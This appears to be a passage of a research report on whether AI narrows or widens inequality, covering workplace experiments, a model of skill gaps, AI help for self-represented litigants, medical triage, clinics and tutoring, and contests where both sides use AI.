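AI helped both more and less educated people, but it helped the less educated more and closed three quarters of the gap in their scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group would outscore about 71 percent of the less educated group without AI and about 55 percent with it. The remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

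The task suited AI because the report contained everything needed to answer and the assistant already had a copy, so participants could skip much of the explaining that delegation usually requires. Scores were also capped at 10. About 21 percent of the more educated participants with AI scored at or near the cap, compared with 13 percent of the less educated, so the test may have hidden part of the remaining gap. Another AI model graded the answers and could have favoured AI-written text, but two students who marked a tenth of the answers by hand gave very similar scores.

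Cruces and colleagues also read the chat logs to see how the two groups used the assistant. Users in both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61 percent of the parts of the task. About two thirds of each group asked the assistant to draft the reply. The more educated users gave somewhat more detailed instructions and organised the conversation better. Overall, 64 percent of users pasted in the assistant's text unchanged, but the more educated users were less likely to do so. Someone who knew only to ask for a draft could therefore get most of the benefit. The differences in technique may account for some of the gap that remained.

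### Professionals with the same job

The evidence that AI helps weaker workers most goes back to early 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave two writing tasks to 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, and let half of them use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. With it, people who had scored badly on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had scored well kept their grade and saved time. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, where 1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly.

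Grades became more equal largely because almost everyone who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. People who spent longer editing didn't get better grades, and unedited ChatGPT output scored as well as the work people submitted with its help.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The gradual introduction let the economists compare agents who had the AI with agents who were still waiting for it. The AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The best agents became slightly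 faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

In another experiment from 2023, which Cruces and colleagues summarise, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the AI's abilities, performance rose by about 43 percent among consultants who had started in the bottom half and 17 percent among those who had started in the top half, so the gap narrowed in relative terms. It also narrowed in absolute terms unless the top half had started with more than two and a half times the bottom half's score, which is unlikely among people who had all got the same competitive job.

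All these experiments keep the task fixed. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that they therefore reveal little about inequality between people who do different jobs, and even less about pay.

### Programmers and students

Experienced open-source programmers seem to have gained more from AI than newcomers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. The researchers compared each American programmer's output at different times, and estimate that using AI at that rate raised the number of contributions by 3.6 percent. Among experienced programmers the increase was 6.2 percent. Newcomers had no clear gain, although they used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared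 with 27 percent for the most experienced.

Experiments with programmers have found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite three field trials with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent and less experienced developers gained more. The trials are better causal evidence because researchers assigned the assistant at random, whereas a programmer in Daniotti's data may simply have used AI more in busy months. A count of contributions also doesn't measure their quality. But both results could be right. A junior employee often gets a clearly defined task and has a senior colleague to review the code, while a newcomer to an open-source project may have to decide what to build and find the mistakes alone. The open-source data end in 2024, so they don't cover the much more capable coding agents of 2026.

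For students, skill at using AI may matter more than academic record. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend three days teaching themselves how large language models (the technology behind chatbots) work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except large language models. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent.

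Students who were good at writing prompts and checking the answers gained significantly more from ChatGPT than other students, but those with high grades or more knowledge of the subject did not. Among these skilled users, beginners gained the most, but beginners without the skill gained much less. On this evidence, AI could narrow the gap between students with stronger and weaker academic backgrounds, but create a new one based on how well they use AI.

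However, it is unclear how the study measured this skill. Anand and Idan list it among students' self-ratings in a survey, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour instead of asking students to rate it. The exam was also about language models, so students who used them well may have already known more about the subject. 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 dropped out of the group with it, which makes the averages harder to compare.

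### Why a gap can shrink and then grow

Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, offer a model that can produce both kinds of result. A job consists of several tasks, and each worker has a level of skill at each task. When AI can do one of the tasks, workers either do it themselves or delegate it, whichever gives the better result. Their effective skill at that task is therefore the higher of two numbers:

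effective skill = max(worker's skill, AI's skill)

Suppose a job consists of analysing figures and dealing with clients, and a worker's output is the sum of their skill scores for the two tasks. X scores 2 for analysis and 8 for dealing with clients, while Y scores 7 and 4. AI can do only the analysis.

| AI's skill at analysis | X's output | Y's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 11 | Y leads by 1 |
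| 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | X leads by 1 |
| 7 | 15 | 11 | X leads by 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 14 | X leads by 4 |

At first only X benefits, because Y is better at analysis than the AI. X catches up with Y when the AI's skill reaches 3, and then overtakes Y. Once the AI is better than Y too, both delegate the analysis and differ only in how well they deal with clients.

An experiment would find that AI at level 3 eliminates the gap and that AI at level 7 makes it four times as large. At level 4, the gap is the same size as without AI, but the workers who were behind are now ahead. Benzell and Myers warn that a study could miss such a reversal if it doesn't follow the same workers over time.

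X and Y are good at different things, but more often, people who are better at one kind of mental work are better at others too. Among 1,618 American workers, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. When one worker is better at both tasks, AI at first helps the other catch up. The gap can grow again later if the tasks depend on each other, because good analysis is worth more to someone who can explain it to a client.

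The model's standard version represents this by setting a worker's output to the square root of their two skills multiplied together. A worker with skills of 1 and 4 then produces 2, and one with skills of 4 and 9 produces 6. If AI does the first task at level 4, the weaker worker produces 4 and the stronger still produces 6, so the gap halves from 4 to 2. At level 16 both workers use AI and produce 8 and 12, so the gap is 4 again. The ratio of their outputs, however, falls from 3 to 1.5 at level 4 and is still 1.5 at level 16. In this example, the gap grows again only when measured as a difference, which is how Benzell and Myers measure inequality.

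The model fits the experiments fairly well. Seven of the ten that Benzell and Myers list found that AI narrowed the gap. The exceptions were the experiments on investment analysis and university debating, and the Kenyan trial of business advice. Benzell and Myers suggest that narrowing was common because the AI was better than the weakest workers but worse than the best, at tasks where abilities tend to be correlated.

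This also means the early results may not last. The experiments in Argentina and with professionals used models between GPT-3 and GPT-4.1, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. If AI now writes a better report than the best human writer, a new experiment would mainly measure the work people still do themselves. If AI did everything better, the gap would disappear. With an AI at level 9 in both tasks, X and Y would each produce 18.

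The same AI could also narrow skill gaps across a country and widen them within a single firm. This could happen because a firm that hires people of similar overall ability will tend to get some who are better at analysis and others who are better with clients, like X and Y. Benzell and Myers derive this from a model of hiring and have no direct evidence of it. AI narrowed the gap among both the support agents and the consultants, but that doesn't refute the model, because the gap between X and Y also narrows at first.

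### Who can judge the output

The model assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are. If Y wrongly trusts an AI of level 3 with the analysis, Y's output falls from 11 to 7 while X's rises to 11. The AI then creates a gap of 4 between them, when it could have closed the gap.

People do trust AI too much. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, recount that when Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the consultants a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used the AI were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked alone. Strong workers can make this mistake too. The best support agents followed the AI's suggestions more closely over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

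Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort it takes to tell good AI output from bad. They argue that AI helps stronger people most when users have to check the output themselves, and weaker people most when someone else has checked it or it is reliably good. This fits the evidence from writing, where the tasks didn't require precise facts. Daniotti and colleagues similarly suggest that senior programmers gain more because they are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

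Dang and Nguyen tested AI-generated study materials in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, students received podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides that a teaching assistant had checked. Marks for that half were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than expected from the other half and the previous year's results. About three quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of marks.

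This supports the argument only weakly. The study covered 170 students in two year groups and didn't assign the materials at random. The average gain also becomes less certain when the lowest marks from the earlier year are excluded. No group received unchecked materials, so extra study guides might have helped weaker students most even if nobody had checked them.

Anand and Idan also found signs that weaker users benefit when an expert does some of the work in advance. They gave some of the beginners who used ChatGPT a list of topics in a sensible order. These students averaged 45 percent in the exam, compared with 38 percent for beginners without the list, and their scores varied less. The list seemed to help students with little AI skill most, although the evidence is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If a list of topics works better than more time, it also requires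 little expert effort, since one list can serve any number of students.

### What people can do when the AI is gone

People who delegate a task may hand in better work without getting better at it themselves. To test this, Cruces and colleagues took the AI assistant away as soon as participants had sent their replies, then asked them what had caused the problem and what the report had contained. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.071 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

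The education gap in this follow-up was 0.300 among people who had worked without AI and 0.200 among those who had been offered it. The experiment can't establish that this difference is real. If it is, AI closed only a third of the gap in what people could do alone, compared with three quarters of the gap in the finished work. The questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so a good score doesn't show that they could solve a new one.

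Among participants who asked the AI for help with most of the task, those who took longer retained more. The slower and faster halves submitted equally good replies, but in the follow-up the slower half scored 0.732 and the faster half scored 0.065. The extra time may not be the whole cause, since people who choose to spend longer may be more interested or more conscientious. The difference remained after Cruces and colleagues accounted for education, age and work experience.

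The customer-support study found better evidence of lasting skill. When the AI system broke down, agents who had been using it still solved problems faster than they had before they started using it. Some of this improvement could come from ordinary experience, but it was greatest among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely. The agents may have learned more than the people in Argentina because they saw suggestions for similar problems day after day and had to use them with real customers.

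Cruces and colleagues cite three other experiments, from 2025 and 2026, in which people who had let AI do the thinking did worse when they later worked without it. In one of them, high-school students had used AI to practise mathematics.

Lasting skill matters less if AI is always available, just as few people now suffer from being slow at long division. But access can end, as it did when Anthropic took Fable offline, and the results from Argentina suggest that much of the education gap would then return. People also need skill to check the AI's work. If senior programmers gain more because they can spot its mistakes, they probably learned this by writing and correcting code themselves. A newcomer who delegates that work may finish more tasks this year but have less chance to develop the same judgement.

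## AI in place of a lawyer, a doctor or a tutor

Workplace experiments mostly study people who would have done the task even without AI. But many people who need a lawyer, a doctor or a tutor get no help, so even a mediocre substitute could be a big improvement. AI has given more people some of this help, but it is much less clear that they win more cases, become healthier or learn more as a result.

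### Legal problems without lawyers

Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, such as evictions, debts and custody disputes, according to the *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which Congress created to fund free legal help, took the figure from a survey of about 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). The survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether AI has since met any of the need.

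The organisations that the Legal Services Corporation funds turn away 1.8 million eligible people a year, about half of those who apply. Only 29 percent of the people they help get full representation, while the rest get advice or brief services. The corporation says it needs $979 million from Congress to keep serving half of eligible applicants, and wants $2.1 billion to serve them all. The difference is about $620 for each extra person. Many people whose income is above the corporation's limit, which is $19,950 a year for a single person in 2026, would also struggle to pay a lawyer.

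Cost is only one obstacle to getting legal help. In the 2022 survey, fewer than half (46 percent) of the people who hadn't sought help with a legal problem gave cost as a reason. Some people may not know they have a legal claim, and a chatbot can point it out even if they only meant to complain about their landlord.

### The rise in lawsuits without a lawyer

Americans have the right to bring a civil case without a lawyer, but federal courts make it hard. Plaintiffs have to show that the court has jurisdiction and state enough facts to survive an early motion to dismiss. They also have to pay a $405 filing fee unless the court waives it.

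In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11 percent for almost two decades, but had risen to 16.8 percent by 2025. They also ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through a commercial detector of AI-written text.

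| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The case figures are for fiscal years ending in September, and the complaint figures are for calendar years. The sample of complaints included many by lawyers, so 18 percent isn't the share of self-represented people who use AI, which could well be higher.

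Nearly all the growth came from people suing without a lawyer. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled from their 2015–2022 average, while those in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly less common. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work after the complaint. In all but six states, people filed more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs hadn't dropped their lawyers.

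These patterns fit well with the idea that AI caused the rise, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no group without it for comparison.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the paper it responds to overstates AI's role in the rise in self-represented filings. Household debt and missed payments have grown since 2021, and self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots. In 2025 the federal government abandoned many consumer-protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

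A weakness of the debt argument is that people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, so they should show up as defendants, but the increase was among plaintiffs. The government's retreat fits the growth in civil rights and consumer cases better. It may account for part of the larger jump in 2025, but it can't explain why the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, before the new administration took office.

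Georgetown's response also questions the reliability of the AI detector, because such tools sometimes flag text by people who write English as a second language and because the benchmark that Shah and Levy rely on didn't include legal documents. But the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain the 18 percent figure. The detector may also miss AI text that someone has rewritten, which would make the true share higher.

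AI use in complaints has clearly grown. It has probably affected the number of lawsuits too, but this is unproven. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says nobody has yet been able to show whether AI leads to cases that otherwise wouldn't have come to court (quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

### How the new cases turned out

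Self-represented plaintiffs' chances have changed little since AI became available. Shah and Levy found that, of the cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of these plaintiffs won outright in either period.

But the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, because there were more cases. If AI led those extra people to go to court, it helped hundreds of them get a settlement each quarter, though a settlement can be worth very little.

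*The New Pro Se*, by Cohen-Sasson, examines whether complaints that seem AI-written do better than others. Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, mostly in civil rights and other federal statutory cases, and scored each on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how often it used words typical of AI writing. The main comparison covers complaints that plaintiffs wrote after ChatGPT's release without using a court form.

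| | Seems AI-written | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, where a judgment clearly favoured one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because it rests on about 3 wins in 47 judgments against 28 in 333. The difference in dismissals is less likely to be due to chance. The complaints that seemed AI-written looked more professional but had worse outcomes.

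Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Courts want facts that make a claim plausible, and AI may be better at producing citations than at drawing out what happened to the plaintiff. AI also removes the effort that used to put people off filing a weak case. A lawyer would tell some clients not to sue, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users.

The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that AI made any particular complaint worse. People whose cases are weak may use AI because lawyers have already turned them down. The method would have flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT existed, so the AI group probably includes some that people wrote themselves. Plaintiffs who used AI only for research or light editing may be in the non-AI group. Many of the recent cases were still open.

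Cohen-Sasson describes the result as access to drafting without a matching gain in access to remedies. Help with drafting still matters to a person who wants a court to hear their complaint, even if they lose. But they would gain much more from a lawyer who won the case.

Law360 Pulse describes two people who sued without a lawyer, with very different results. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached some 80 lawyers and organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, but none took the cases. He and his son used AI to draft and file the suits, and partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. The other plaintiff filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI's help, and the court dismissed her whole case. James Tyminski, whose firm represents the defendant, thinks she would have recovered something if she'd had a lawyer.

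### Who gained access to the courts

Zhong's problem was that lawyers didn't want his case, and he is probably not who most people have in mind when they hope AI will help the poor. Fee waivers give a rough idea of what share of self-represented plaintiffs are poor, because to get one, people must declare that they can't afford the fee. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 42.3 percent of self-represented filings had a waiver before ChatGPT and 35.9 percent had one afterwards.

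The average number of self-represented filings rose by 55 percent, so these rates imply that filings with a fee waiver grew by about 31 percent and filings without one by about 72 percent. More poor people filed, but the number of filers who could pay the fee grew more than twice as fast. AI may have narrowed the gap between people who can afford a lawyer and people who nearly can, while helping the poorest less. Complaints that seemed AI-written were about as likely as others to come with a fee waiver.

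Cases in federal court are also harder than most people's legal problems. State and local courts hear over 90 percent of American civil cases, mostly under simpler rules. A tenant answering an eviction notice may get more help from AI than someone pleading a civil rights claim. Shah and Levy expect self-representation to rise more in state and local courts, but their study doesn't cover them. Neither study randomly assigned some litigants to use AI and others to go without it.

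Older research on human help suggests that the amount of help matters. Shah and Levy cite a randomised study in a Massachusetts court by Greiner and colleagues (2013) as evidence that legal assistance improves results. Cohen-Sasson cites the same study to support the sceptics' view that surface-level assistance often doesn't. A chatbot that drafts a complaint but gives the plaintiff no help at the hearing is closer to surface-level assistance.

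### More work for the same judges

Every motion, response, order and hearing adds an entry to a case's record, called the docket. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the number of cases. Entries per case also rose by 23 percent in cases handled by lawyers.

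Cases don't yet take longer to finish. But Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990, and current guidance forbids judges to use AI to draft opinions. If filings keep growing, people may wait longer for a decision, including those who never used AI.

Georgetown's response objects to calling poor people's lawsuits a burden. It points out that companies also use AI to file debt claims, and that they win many of these only because the debtor never responds. Such claims could take up far more court time than individuals' complaints, and AI might help debtors most by prompting them to respond.

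### What patients do with a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on how AI models judge medical urgency, cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to get care.

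The best evidence on how well this works comes from a British experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults descriptions of common medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

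Some participants could use one of three AI models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the open-weight Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The others could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as Britain's National Health Service site. Bean and colleagues also gave the full descriptions straight to the models, to test them without a person in between.

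| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions it in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant includes it in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition nearly every time, but most people who used them did not. The odds of naming one were 76 percent higher for people without AI, which implies that a little under half of them did. AI made no clear difference to whether people chose the right course of action, and only about 43 percent of all participants did. The models alone chose correctly only 56 percent of the time.

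The models did worse in the table's second row than in the first because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Results fell again in the third row because, in about half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the user didn't include one in the answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

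These two difficulties, explaining the task and checking the result, limit delegation in general. A doctor reduces both by asking questions until the important symptoms come out and then recommending one course of action. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late (2026)* argues that tests of medical AI usually skip the questioning because they start from a case that is already properly written up.

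Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The experiment may make AI look worse than it is. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain would probably describe it more carefully. The data are from autumn 2024, and the best models have improved a lot since then. They may now ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did when they used it.

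Products made for health questions have had problems too. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a free service that advises people on how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *CARE-Bench* reports that the service recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies, and too much in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have treated at home. Too little urgency can kill someone, while too much mostly wastes time and money, which matters more to a patient who has to pay for the visit or lose a day's wages.

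### Chatbots with a narrower job

AI health tools have done better when they had a narrower task or led into a consultation with a person. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a purpose-built symptom checker made users less uncertain and led to more appropriate decisions about care. Tools like this usually take users through a series of questions, so they don't have to know which symptoms matter.

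Researchers and local people in China together designed a chatbot to prepare patients for a consultation. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a randomised trial with 2,113 people from cities and rural areas in 11 provinces. Those who used the chatbot first scored 2.95 on a test of health awareness, compared with 2.34 for those who only had the consultation, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This main result doesn't show whether anyone got better treatment or became healthier.

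Google tested a chatbot that asks the questions itself by having it take medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up to six of them (Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026)). The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. Constant supervision also takes up the doctors' time that such a chatbot is supposed to save.

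Chatbots for mental health have had mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026), Xi reports that Heinz and colleagues found a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but it is what many people would otherwise get. In *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (2026), Shroff reports that a chatbot didn't help women with anxiety or depression around the time of pregnancy and birth.

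### AI in clinics without doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, many patients instead see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Better advice for these officers could matter a lot, because in low- and middle-income countries 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system.

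On written cases, AI looks like a good source of medical advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found that leading models outscored Kenyan clinicians. It cites a study from Rwanda in which models beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and still outscored them when the cases were in Kinyarwanda.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether an AI assistant for clinicians helps real patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi to work with or without the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, so officers didn't have to write a prompt or decide when to ask for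 help.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. Failures included coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. But the groups were spread unevenly across clinics and officers. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible.

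Even a small benefit could be worth paying for, because the AI cost only 4 cents per patient. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, AI usage cost about $8 per failure prevented, excluding the cost of building and running the system. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which is more than the AI cost.

Officers often didn't act on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. Officers followed it fully in only about 20 percent of cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The panel thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Like the British participants, the officers had access to medical knowledge that they didn't always use.

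The clearest improvement was in the officers' notes. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes written with AI. A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that better notes mean better care. Health workers received AI feedback on their plans and changed what they prescribed for more than half of their patients. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the plans made with AI, but doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

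Laboratory results were consistent with the on-site doctors' assessments. Health workers using AI ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that did, and they didn't detect significantly more disease. AI may have improved their notes more than their examinations, much as it added citations to complaints without making them more successful. If so, the better notes in Kenya are weak evidence of better care.

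Penda's clinics already audit their work and review staff performance, so AI may have had less to improve there than it would in an ordinary public clinic. GPT-4o is also an old model, but a better one would still depend on what the officer notices and types in.

### Tutors

Price is the main barrier to private tutoring. At $40 an hour, a weekly one-hour lesson through a 36-week school year costs $1,440, or 96 hours' pay for a parent who earns $15 an hour. Unlike a free online course, an AI tutor can answer a child's questions and go over the same mistake repeatedly.

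Three randomised trials from 2026 reached very different results:

| Trial | How students got the tutor | Result | Equivalent for a median student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of lessons led by a teacher | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | From the 50th to about the 60th percentile |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor | Little change due to AI |
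| A US university | Access through courses taught by 30 instructors | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations | From the 50th to about the 36th percentile |

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that students who used an AI tutor made gains equal to more than a year of typical progress. Google DeepMind has an interest in the result because it makes Gemini, the model behind the tutor. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor could widen the gap between children in the same classroom while narrowing the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries.

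*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee in which students seldom used the AI tutor. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much they would have learned from using it regularly. It provides better evidence of what happens when a school makes a tutor available and leaves 12-year-olds to use it on their own. When rich families pay for a human tutor, they are also paying for someone to turn up at a set time and make sure the child does some maths.

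The university result is the most worrying. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course and found lower final grades where students had the tutor. This may be because students let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves, as high-school maths students did in the earlier experiment. But the Texas students who spent three days studying with ChatGPT did better in their exam than those without it, so AI doesn't always harm university students.

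### Professional involvement and what stays scarce

In the trials, AI did not always help when a professional or teacher stayed involved. A teacher led the lessons in Sierra Leone, and students learned more. Clinicians used the AI in Kenya and Nigeria, but patients had no clear benefit. The American university students also had instructors, and their grades fell.

What the professional does seems to matter more. The teacher in Sierra Leone could get a whole class to use the tutor, which nobody managed in Tennessee. A clinician who orders the right test gives the AI information that a patient at home can't provide. But an officer who ignores a correct alert adds little, and a busy one may see the alert as an interruption. The trials differ in too many other ways to prove this, and none compared the same AI tool with and without a professional.

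People who get help from AI may still lack what they need next. A self-represented plaintiff with a good complaint still needs a judge's time, and the number of judges doesn't rise with the number of complaints. Similarly, a patient who can't afford medicine gains little from a cheap diagnosis. In Kenya, patients in the AI group spent an average of $3.71 on antibiotics alone, over 90 times the 4 cents that the AI cost.

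The other things people need to make use of AI help matter for equality because they are easier to get with money. A well-off patient can take the chatbot's list of possible illnesses to a private doctor the same afternoon, and a well-off parent can sit with a child who would otherwise quit the AI tutor after five minutes. Well-off people would therefore get more out of AI even if it were equally good for everyone. The exception is help that needs almost nothing else to be useful, such as telling a tenant that an eviction notice is invalid or a parent that a rash will go away by itself. Free advice of this kind could do the most for people who have nobody else to ask, provided that it is right and they can tell when to trust it.

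## Contests in which both sides have AI help

Giving everyone the same AI can close the access gap in a contest without changing who wins. Help with a job application is less useful when the other applicants have it too, because the employer will still hire only one of them. The same is true of help with haggling over a price, arguing a legal dispute or applying to a selective university. By contrast, advice that a rash will go away by itself is just as useful to a parent if every other parent gets it.

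### The contest formula

Economists often assume that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort:

chance of winning = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is one side's effective effort and b is the other's, whether people or machines supply it. The formula works like a raffle in which each unit of effort counts as one ticket. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, call this the ratio or "Tullock" form, after the economist Gordon Tullock, and note that economists apply such formulas to contests ranging from sports to armed conflict.

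Suppose a tenant and a landlord argue over a deposit. The tenant can put in 1 unit of effort and the landlord 4.

| | Tenant's effort | Landlord's effort | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| AI adds 10 for the tenant only | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| AI adds 10 for each side | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| AI multiplies each side's effort by ten | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The tenant buys 10 units of AI help and the landlord 40 | 11 | 44 | 20% |

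AI help raises the tenant's chance of winning by 53 percentage points if the landlord has none, but by only 24 points if the landlord gets the same amount. The tenant gains nothing if AI multiplies what each side could already do, or if the landlord can afford four times as much AI help. Equal access therefore levels a contest only if AI adds a similar amount to each side's abilities. Free chatbots for everyone might do that, but richer people can also pay for the better models and more numerous agents that Sharp and colleagues describe.

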